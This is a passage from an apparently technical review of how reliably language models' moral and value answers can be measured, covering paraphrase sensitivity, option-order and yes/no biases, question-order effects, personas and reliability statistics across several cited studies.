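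|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 29.3% | 31.1% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 27% | 25.4% | 26% |

The figures for the scenarios refer to the choice of action. A flip rate over ten repeats is a strict measure, because a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give a different one at least once on 65% of items. Each rate compares answers to a single wording, so it measures sampling noise, and the similar rates for the original and reworded versions don't show that the models ignore wording.

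The retention rate compares answers across wordings, and Mistral-7B did badly on it. The model never changed its questionnaire answers over ten repeats, yet after minor changes to the prompt it kept its original answer only 20.51% of the time. With six options, random picks would match about 17% of the time. Repeating prompts alone would have made the model look perfectly reliable. Retention was generally higher for the scenarios, but they have only two options, so random picks would match half the time.

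### Retelling everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested larger models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that there was too little information. The posts were then changed using three surface edits, two retellings and six persuasive additions, such as a sentence saying that the narrator's friends took their side. A flip is a verdict on an edited story that differs from the most common verdict in three runs of the original.

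| Model | Three runs of the original not unanimous | Surface edits | Retellings | Persuasive additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as the noise level and conclude that the surface edits are largely within it. However, that column counts how often three runs fail to be unanimous, whereas a flip is a single verdict that differs from the majority of those runs. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability 0.9 and one other verdict the rest of the time, three runs fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth run differs from their majority only 12% of the time. Whatever the probability, when two verdicts compete, the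 second figure is between a third and two thirds of the first. The overall noise level of 8.3% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of about 3% to 5.5%. Surface edits, such as a different weather report, slightly exceed that rate, so they seem to have a small effect.

The retellings had a much larger effect. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", changed 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version changed 21.3%, even though the narrator was still telling the story. That version removed all references to the forum, and its instructions replaced the forum's verdict labels. In one example, the question of whether the narrator was an asshole for calling spousal love conditional became whether they were "at fault". A person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole. Much of the 24.3% average may therefore reflect different questions and labels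 rather than a different narrator.

Surface edits flipped verdicts in both directions, so they add noise to an average score but little bias. The retellings shifted verdicts from blaming one side to blaming both or neither, which would bias the average no matter how many stories the battery contained.

Rewording flipped verdicts more often on ambiguous stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 original stories 15 times and measured the spread of its verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, where a split of ten to five between two verdicts scores about 0.4. The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% for stories with a spread near 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. Across stories, the correlation between spread and flip rate was between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model, so repeating the original prompt is a useful but rough way to predict which items will be sensitive to wording.

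They also sorted flips by the original verdict. Verdicts flipped 54.0% of the time when no one was at fault, 50.6% when everyone was, 29.8% when the narrator was, and 8.9% when the other party was. The order is plausible, but the sizes are doubtful. The other party was at fault in 55.6% of the original verdicts, so these rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The preprint gives a second figure, 30.2%, for stories where no one was at fault.

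### An unrelated passage before the question

Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and three models with three or four billion parameters, using 30 short texts and 30 images with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood. They report changes in probability instead of flips. The table gives the average probability that a model chooses the action that follows a moral rule in MoralChoice scenarios where the other action breaks it.

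| Model | Obvious cases: no passage | Obvious cases: neutral | Obvious cases: unpleasant | Hard cases: no passage | Hard cases: neutral | Hard cases: unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

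Llama-3.2-3B had the largest fall, about 30 points, but neutral passages, such as one about untangling hair after a party, already lowered the probability by 20 points, so most of the fall was not due to mood. The passages averaged 941 characters and the scenarios have one sentence of context, so this small model may have lost track of the question. For Qwen3-4B, the probability dropped only with unpleasant passages. For GPT-4.1, it barely changed.

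Obvious cases moved more than hard ones here, which seems to contradict the results for the Reddit stories, but the two measures differ. An average probability near 100% can move far only by falling, while answers to hard cases can move in both directions and cancel out.

Shaw and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help and made the effect larger in two of them. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect in the obvious cases but did not remove it.

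### When a rewording changes the question

One objection to all these results is that some changed answers are correct. Readers reasonably assume that a writer mentions something because it matters, so adding or removing a detail can change the question. In one of the surface edits by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Gemini removed a sentence with the narrator's height, age and weight from a story about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. The narrator's weight may well be relevant there. The persuasive additions go further and supply some evidence for a verdict, such as a statement that most people think the narrator overreacted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that verdicts may reasonably shift in such cases, and that retelling a story can change how responsible the people in it appear.

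The unrelated passages have a similar problem. The scenarios are in the second person, and the prompt gives the passage, then the word "Later", and then asks what "you" would do. A passage about an unpleasant encounter therefore reads as something that happened earlier in that person's day. Qwen3-4B's reasoning included the possibility that a bad experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. That is relevant to predicting what someone would do, but not to judging what they ought to do. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective.

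Two versions of a question are equivalent for practical purposes if people give the same answer to both about as often as they would to one version asked twice. Any additional flips by a model are then error. People who answered several versions were highly consistent, with 95% and 91% agreement among the undergraduates and a kappa of 0.90 among the students. By this standard, Mistral-7B's 20.51% is almost entirely error.

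But these benchmarks probably overstate how consistent people are. The 81 people in the paraphrase study by Moore and colleagues each saw every paraphrase of a question, so they could recognise a repeat and stay consistent on purpose. A model that gets each version in a separate call cannot do this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took precautions against recognition, and 49% of their participants' ratings changed. A fairer benchmark would separate the versions by a few days and have another group answer the identical wording twice, so researchers could subtract the effect of time.

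Neither 2026 study has even a flattering human benchmark. The reviewers who checked the retold stories judged whether the conflict had survived, not who was to blame, so it is unknown how much of the 24.3% people would share. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The direction matches, but those experiments measured behaviour in real situations, and critics dispute their validity. They don't estimate how far people's answers to these scenarios would move.

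### What averaging over wordings repairs

Averaging over paraphrases reduces the error that comes from any one phrase. Suppose a battery has m dilemmas, each in k wordings, with n repeats of every wording. If the three kinds of error are independent, then

variance of the average = σ²(item)/m + σ²(wording)/(m × k) + σ²(noise)/(m × k × n)

The first term reflects how much a model's answers differ between dilemmas, the second how much they differ between wordings of the same dilemma, and the third the sampling noise. If the three standard deviations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 scale points, the average over 20 dilemmas, with one wording and one repeat each, has a standard error of 0.22. Using five wordings per dilemma reduces it to 0.19, but using twenty reduces it only to 0.18, because extra wordings don't reduce the first term. At that point, the only way to improve the estimate much is to add new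 dilemmas.

Averaging across wordings also does not remove errors that affect every wording, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever a statement claims. Paraphrases written by a single model probably share habits of style, so they are not a random sample of the ways people would ask. If one paraphrase changes the meaning, the average combines answers to two different questions.

Ceron and colleagues analysed a model's political stance only on statements where its answer was consistent in every test of rewording and label order. This made most models' stances vary less between prompt templates. The same filter would be a poor way to choose a reference set for detecting drift, though, because the remaining items tend to be saturated.

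Testing several wordings also helps researchers interpret score drift after a model update. A change in only one wording's score suggests that the model now reacts differently to a phrase. A similar change across all wordings is better evidence of a more general shift.

It is tempting to count the 100 answers from 20 dilemmas in five wordings as 100 independent items. With the numbers above, that would give a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.19. Answers to wordings of the same dilemma resemble each other, and the formula for clustered data takes this into account:

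effective number of items = (m × k) / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between answers to two wordings of the same dilemma, ρ, is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.65, so the 100 answers carry as much information as 28 independent ones.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a model before and after an update. Stable differences between dilemmas cancel out in the comparison, but an update can affect some dilemmas and not others, and the answers to five wordings of a euthanasia dilemma will mostly shift together. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should therefore resample whole dilemmas, with all their wordings.

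## The order of options and the form of the answer

The way a model is asked to answer a dilemma can push it towards one side, and four such effects are easy to confuse. An option-order effect is a preference for whichever option the prompt lists first, or last. A label effect is a preference for a particular answer name, such as "B" over "A" or "no" over "yes". A polarity effect appears when a model's position depends on whether the question asks if it approves of an action or if it opposes it. A question-order effect can arise when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones.

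People show similar effects in surveys. Many tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. Several studies from 2024 looked for such effects in language models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka examined the order of options in multiple-choice questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner questioned the survey answers that models give. Tjuatja and colleagues tested models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation for five human survey biases, including acquiescence. Braun notes that changes to the prompt altered the answers, but in no consistent pattern.

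Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The models too often gave the same answer to both questions, and rewording the question affected their answers far more than it affects people's.

### Splitting an answer into a stance and a pull

Suppose that one course of action in a dilemma breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that a model sides with this action when "yes" is the answer in its favour, because the question asks whether the model approves. Let p₋ be the probability that it sides with the action when "no" is the answer in its favour, because the question asks whether the model opposes it. Huang calls the two questions a flip pair and computes two numbers from them:

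z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The pull, b, is how much more often the model sides with the action when "yes" means supporting it. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.5, both are 0.4. A single question, put on the same scale, gives 2p − 1, so a researcher who asked only about approval would get 0.8 and report strong support, while one who asked only about opposition would get 0 and report none. The same arithmetic works for option order, with p₊ for the prompt that lists the action first and p₋ for the prompt that lists it second.

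The calculation depends on pairing answers by meaning, and doing this with Braun's counts gives a different result from Braun's. Braun put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models, all since superseded. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. But for the disagreement question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had picked the second option ("void"), although "no" there means "valid", the first option.

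| Model | Chose the first option out of two | Agreed with it | Did not disagree with it | Stance z | Pull b towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | −0.37 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | −0.54 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.15 | −0.02 |

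Four of the models are biased towards answering "yes", and GPT-4o has almost no such bias. All five endorsed the first option less often in both yes/no versions than when they chose between two options. Option order may explain part of that difference, since the two-option version always listed the same option first. The prompts also listed "Yes" before "No", so the bias towards "yes" may come from either the word or its position.

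### Huang's crossed battery

Huang, the preprint's sole author, designed the battery of 20 dilemmas to separate these sources. The dilemmas concern subjects such as sacrifice, redistribution of money and assisted dying, and 19 of them come word for word from earlier studies. Huang tested the ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ by model and by how much reasoning the request allows. The study made 1.35 million calls, each a new conversation at temperature 1. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, which are about a vet.

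Huang first estimated each model's stance without yes/no questions, as a baseline for measuring the pull. The model rated how acceptable the action was and, in a separate call, how acceptable the alternative was. The difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, is the graded stance θ. Each θ is an average over 24 forms of the rating question, which vary the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, the wording, and whether the model rates the action or the alternative.

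Ratings also depend on format. The spread of θ across equivalent forms ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, about 90% of that spread came from the form and the rest from sampling noise. Even so, the generalisability coefficient, which here measures how well one randomly chosen form preserves the order of the dilemmas, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The pulls in the yes/no questions were much larger, up to 0.9.

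To tell the word from its place, Huang asked both the approval and the opposition question with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first, which makes a 2×2 design. When "yes" comes first, the word pull and the position pull act in the same direction. When "no" comes first, they act against each other:

b("yes" first) = word + position

b("no" first) = word − position

The word pull is half the sum of the two results, and the position pull is half their difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull in the study, −0.91 with "yes" first. The minimum is −1, so the model was answering "no" to almost everything and neither approved of an action nor opposed it. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. The size of these figures is less certain than their direction, because Huang obtained complete sets of usable answers for only 43% of the planned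 blocks.

A model that often answers "yes" might favor the word itself, or it might favor affirming whatever the question proposes. The 2×2×2 design replaces the words with letters and tells the model which letter means yes. It varies the question's polarity, the meaning of the letters and the printed order, which makes eight prompts per dilemma. Across the eight prompts, any preference for "A" or for the first option cancels out, as does the model's stance on the dilemma. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming "verdict attachment". It ranges from −1 for a model that always denies to +1 for a model that always affirms.

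| Configuration | Pull with "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
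| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary flip test, since its pull is close to zero. Its verdict attachment of +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58) is the largest in the study. Combined with its average stance of −0.28 in the same eight prompts, this means it said it approved of the greater-good action in about 57% of cases and opposed it in about 85%. A coherent respondent's two percentages would add up to 100. The flip test may miss this because a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancel out when the answers are yes and no, or because the attachment only develops when the labels are arbitrary.

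Huang found the same attachment in GPT-5.6-Luna with five pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning, from +0.16 to +0.42. Huang then reversed the questions by asking about one course of action or the other, instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose". In this version, "yes" favoured the greater good in one question and the moral rule in the other. The verdict attachment with the labels A and B fell to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a word pull of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still answered "no" to nearly everything. The +0.42 therefore applies to GPT-5.6-Luna's answers to questions about approving and opposing, and may not describe the model more generally.

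Answering "no" to both questions need not be a bias, since a respondent with no view on a matter can truthfully say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. But such a respondent should give the same pair of answers when A and B replace "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, as its verdict attachment was close to zero, so the word "no" more likely caused its answers.

All 23 configurations had at least one pull whose 95% interval excludes zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and excluding effects under 0.05. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently less affected. Reasoning usually reduced the pulls, but not equally. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word pull at about −0.15. Requests for a little reasoning often had no effect, because Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1%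 of calls at the low setting.

### When a small pull means little

A pull can be small because the model resists the format or because the dilemmas are too easy to show it. Huang separates the two by fitting a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the stance from the graded ratings. The susceptibility, m, is how far the format shifts the model's tipping point, in the same units as θ. The second parameter, s, measures how gradually the answers change from always "no" to always "yes" around that point, so a model with a large s gives a mix of both answers over a wider range of θ. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the curve gives the following results.

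| Graded stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Pull b | Stance z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly balanced) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 (clear-cut) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The model is the same in every row, but the pull falls from 0.76 to zero as the dilemma gets easier. At a stance of 0.8 the answers are saturated, so a battery of such dilemmas would make every model look free of format bias.

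Three configurations with an average pull near zero illustrate the difference. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of its 18 dilemmas close to the tipping point, where any susceptibility should show, and its fitted word susceptibility was only −0.03. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, so a modest effect is still possible. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas close to the tipping point, and the fit attributes its small average to saturation, which hid a sizeable pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data barely constrain its susceptibility.

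Huang tested the fit by using it to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predictions, fixed before the yes/no answers were analysed, were an average word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For the position pull, the average from the old dilemmas would have been a better predictor than the fit. The curve is useful for diagnosing saturation but is a weak guide to how the format will affect a particular item.

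### Answers without a format

One way to avoid these effects is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang gave 21 of the configurations a dilemma and asked what they would do, without offering a scale, lettered options or a yes/no choice. Judge models from two families then classified each reply as favouring the greater good, favouring the rule, or committing to neither. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Their classifications matched in 99.3% of cases, and every disagreement was about whether the reply took a side.

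Stances from the free-text answers correlated with the graded ratings at a median of r = 0.87 across the dilemmas, and just as highly with the balanced stance z from the yes/no questions. So three procedures with different weaknesses put the dilemmas in much the same order for a given model. But a correlation ignores any constant difference, so the three could still give different results for how far a model leans towards the greater good overall. One of the judge families also comes from a company whose models were among those tested. The free-text method requires an additional call per answer, but a single question per dilemma avoids the biases that the eight crossed prompts are meant to cancel.

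### Does averaging recover a preference?

The most public argument about option order concerns *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a utility that varies around a mean. The outcome with the higher mean is the more likely choice, and larger variances make choices less predictable.

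Critics pointed out that in several cases the order of the options affected the choice more than the outcomes did. A model that always picks the first option chooses a given outcome with probability 1 when it is listed first and 0 when it is listed second, which averages to 0.5. The critics suspected that the fitted utilities described weak preferences at best. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that always picking the first option is how some models express indifference. Defenders added that order is only one of many things that make choices unpredictable, so the variance in the utility model already accounts for it, and that this variance shrinks as language models grow.

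Both sides agree that averaging removes order from the score, but they disagree about what an average of 0.5 means. If the model has no preference and takes the first option to break the tie, 0.5 is correct. But in Huang's formula, a model with a graded stance of 0.3 and s = 0.1 would choose the outcome 95% of the time without any order pull. With a strong order pull of m = 1, the same model would average 0.5, so averaging would hide its preference. A model that ignored the outcomes altogether would also average 0.5 on every retest.

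If order only breaks ties, its effect should be largest when the model has little preference between the options. Huang's results partly fit this, because the answers to a flip pair diverged most when the graded stance was near zero. However, a tie does not by itself produce a pull. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was close to the tipping point on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini on 17, but the word pull was −0.70 for Claude and about zero for GPT-5.4-mini.

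*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a more direct test. Two models compared 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders, and the pairs were grouped by how strongly human raters preferred one argument. The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, reversed its choice on 16.6% of the pairs that people found nearly equal and on only 2.6% of those with a clear human favourite, which looks like tie-breaking. The smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, reversed its choice on 35.1% and 22.7% respectively. It seems unlikely that it was indifferent about more than a fifth of the pairs with a clear human favourite, although a model's preferences need not match those of the raters. The test concerned the quality of arguments, not values, but the results suggest that the tie-breaking defence holds better for large models than for small ones.

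Comparing many pairs can also recover preferences that order hides in a single pair. Suppose that order decides every choice between outcomes whose utilities differ by less than 0.4, and that three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The middle outcome ties with each of the others, but the third beats the first, so the data still place the middle one between them. This works only if enough of the pairs differ in utility by more than the effect of order. Researchers can check this by reporting both b and z for every pair. When z is zero, a b of zero means the model chose at random, and a b of 1 means order alone decided the choice.

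### The order of the questions

Questionnaires add another kind of order effect. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (accepted at AAAI 2026), using two personality questionnaires with 71 statements in total, each rated from 1 to 5. Personality is not the same as values, but value questionnaires use the same kind of item and scale. The main experiments covered 23 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and the tests of reasoning added six more models.

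Tosato and colleagues had models rate statements one at a time, with earlier answers kept in the conversation. They shuffled the statements into 250 random orders and set the temperature to 0 to limit sampling noise. They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's ratings of each statement across the orders, which would be zero if the order had no effect. Even the largest models, with more than 400 billion parameters, had standard deviations above 0.3 points.

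A standard deviation of 0.3 is smaller than it may sound. A model has this standard deviation if it rates a statement 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. If the changes in ratings were independent, a trait score that averages nine statements would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They may not be independent, because one unusual early answer could influence all the answers after it. The variation was greater for small models.

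Tosato and colleagues also tested other changes to the procedure and measured whether the answers became more or less variable.

| Change | Models | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | all 23 | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Paraphrased statements, compared with shuffling alone | 19 below 50 billion parameters | no clear change (p = 0.24) |
| Paraphrased statements, compared with shuffling alone | 4 above 50 billion | higher (p < 0.01) |
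| Keeping the conversation history | 19 below 50 billion | higher (p < 0.001) |
| Keeping the conversation history | 4 above 50 billion | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Buddhist monk persona | main set | lower (p = 0.005) |
| Teacher persona | main set | lower (p = 0.02) |
| Antisocial persona | main set | no clear change (p = 0.26) |
| Schizophrenia persona | main set | higher (p < 0.05) |
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models | higher (p < 0.01) |
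| Statements rewritten to suit a language model | main set | no clear change (p = 0.29) |

With only four models, a signed-rank test across models cannot reach significance, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. The tests must therefore treat individual questions as the observations. They show that the paraphrases and the conversation history affected these four models, but they are weaker evidence about large models in general. Tosato and colleagues also state that misaligned personas increase variability, but only one of the two clinical personas increased it significantly.

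Reasoning may reduce the constant pull in one direction, which Huang measured, while increasing the spread of the answers, which Tosato and colleagues measured. This would explain why their result on reasoning seems to contradict Huang's finding that reasoning reduced the largest format pulls. Tosato and colleagues also ran the reasoning experiment at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform badly at 0. Some of the extra variation is therefore probably sampling noise that would appear even if the order of the questions stayed the same.

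Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour, and contrast them with people, who keep a relatively stable view of themselves. But their experiment did not ask people to fill in the questionnaire in different orders, and the retests by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that people are not very steady either.

A researcher can avoid the question-order effect by putting every statement in a separate call. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling the statements then adds no variation. This makes the measurement repeatable, but it only measures how the model answers at the start of a conversation. To learn how a model answers after other questions, a researcher has to keep the questions in one conversation, and should average over several orders and report the spread.

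### Training a model to ignore the order

Flips between orders may be a sign of unreliable judgment, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether reducing them improves the judgment. They trained Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each argued from five ethical positions. The model wrote eight answers to every prompt, compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments that won. When its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

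They then gave the model the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios from the MoralChoice battery in both orders. Reversing the options changed the answer in 14.3% of scenarios before training and 6.6% after. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the original flips were probably noise. Those flips would also become rarer if training made the model favor one option more strongly, so the flip rate alone doesn't show whether the order of the options had lost its influence.

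Other measures of moral judgment did not improve. When everyday conflicts from an advice forum were told from each side, the model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. The rate at which it accepted the narrator's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and it also rose when a larger model rescored the answers. Accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The exact figures are uncertain because the study ran each version of the training only once, on one small model, but two variants of the training both led to fewer flips and no less siding with the narrator.

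The gain in consistency did not extend to other tasks either. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments by other writers, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5% of cases, compared with 29.9% before training. Without training, adding four well-chosen examples to the prompt reduced flips on the scenarios to 2.1% and reduced how often the model sided with the narrator to 26.8%. With the same examples, however, the model accepted the narrator's framing in 29.0% of cases.

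## Personas, earlier conversation and deployment setting

A model's answers to the same questions, worded identically and in a balanced format, change when the prompt tells it to play a character, when a long conversation comes before the questions, or when the questions come up while it is writing an article. Questionnaire studies usually leave out such situations, but people who use deployed models create them constantly.

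### Two kinds of stability

Psychologists who follow people over several years measure the stability of values in two ways. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another on a single value, such as whether those who care most about tradition at 20 still care most about it at 28. Ipsative stability is how well one person's values keep their order of priority, such as whether someone who puts benevolence above power still does so years later. Both are correlations between two rankings. With a language model, researchers can compare two contexts instead of two dates, and use personas in place of people.

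The scores below are invented. Each cell gives a persona's score on the scale from 1 to 6, first after a chat about chess and then after a chat about a poem.

| Persona | Benevolence | Tradition | Power | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5.8, then 5.1 | 3.6, then 4.0 | 2.0, then 2.3 | 1 |
| Judge | 5.2, then 5.3 | 4.4, then 4.5 | 2.6, then 2.5 | 1 |
| Farmer | 5.0, then 5.5 | 4.8, then 4.3 | 2.2, then 2.1 | 1 |
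| Rank-order stability | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

All three personas rank benevolence first, tradition second and power last after both chats, so their ipsative stability is perfect. But the nurse scores highest of the three on benevolence after the chess chat and lowest after the poem, and the order of the personas on that value reverses. The scores therefore can't show which persona cares most about other people. Averaged over the three values, rank-order stability is zero.

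### Small talk before the questionnaire

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, applied both measures to 21 models from six families, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all of which are now obsolete. They used the 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers ten values. Before the questionnaire, the model chatted with a second copy of itself that played a human user. The user's first message set one of five topics: writing a poem, telling a joke, the battle of Hastings, a chess opening or correcting a sentence. The two copies then exchanged three messages. The researchers asked each item separately, after the same chat each time.

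In the tests of rank-order stability, the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable, with an average correlation between topics of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the famous people. Most of the others scored much lower, such as GPT-3.5, with 0.15 to 0.20 on the Tolkien characters, depending on the version. Without a persona, Mixtral's ipsative stability was 0.84.

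Kovač and colleagues compared these figures with two studies of young people. Rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, and ipsative stability over the same periods was 0.66 and 0.59. They argue that the comparison favours the models, because growing up is a bigger change than switching from chess to poetry, and famous characters should be more settled than children. A model that scores lower than people is therefore less stable than they are, but a higher score doesn't show human-like stability.

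Their main results only compare chats on different topics. Results from two separate chats about chess would not agree perfectly either, since the models write a new chat each time, so some of the gap between 0.43 and 1 must be noise unrelated to the topic.

The 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly everybody puts caring for others above dominating them, so even two unrelated respondents will rank their values in a similar order. For many combinations of model and prompt, the average rankings that Rozen and colleagues obtained correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking from 49 cultural groups. Those correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.84, since averages agree better than single profiles do and that study used 19 values instead of ten. Still, a high ipsative correlation is evidence of a model's own value profile only if it clearly exceeds the correlation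 between that model and others.

When Kovač and colleagues extended the conversation from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability on the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Its ipsative stability hardly changed, so each character kept a steady profile of values. The researchers concluded that the characters drift towards a similar set of values. If the error stayed constant, the drop in correlation means that the standard deviation of the real differences between characters roughly halved.

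In later work on personas, Tosato and colleagues found that some personas made ratings steadier and one made them less steady. Other researchers have tested newer models without personas, varying the task or the preceding text, and report large effects.

### Why personas raise reliability coefficients

Having a model play many characters can produce an excellent reliability coefficient even if each character's answers are no more precise. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models with personality questionnaires. They began each prompt with one of 50 short biographies, which they combined with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the answer scale to make 1,250 simulated respondents. They say they needed this variation to test reliability at all. In one model, two items still got the same answer from every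 simulated respondent, so the researchers had to drop them before calculating the coefficients.

Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters, a model trained to follow instructions, had average reliability coefficients, including Cronbach's alpha, in the mid to high 0.90s. These are similar to the coefficients of a very good test given to people. The version without that training had alphas ranging from −0.55 to 0.67.

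To see how much of such a figure comes from the personas, suppose three items measure the same value, each with an independent error of 0.5 scale points.

| Standard deviation of true scores between personas | Average correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha | Error of the three-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

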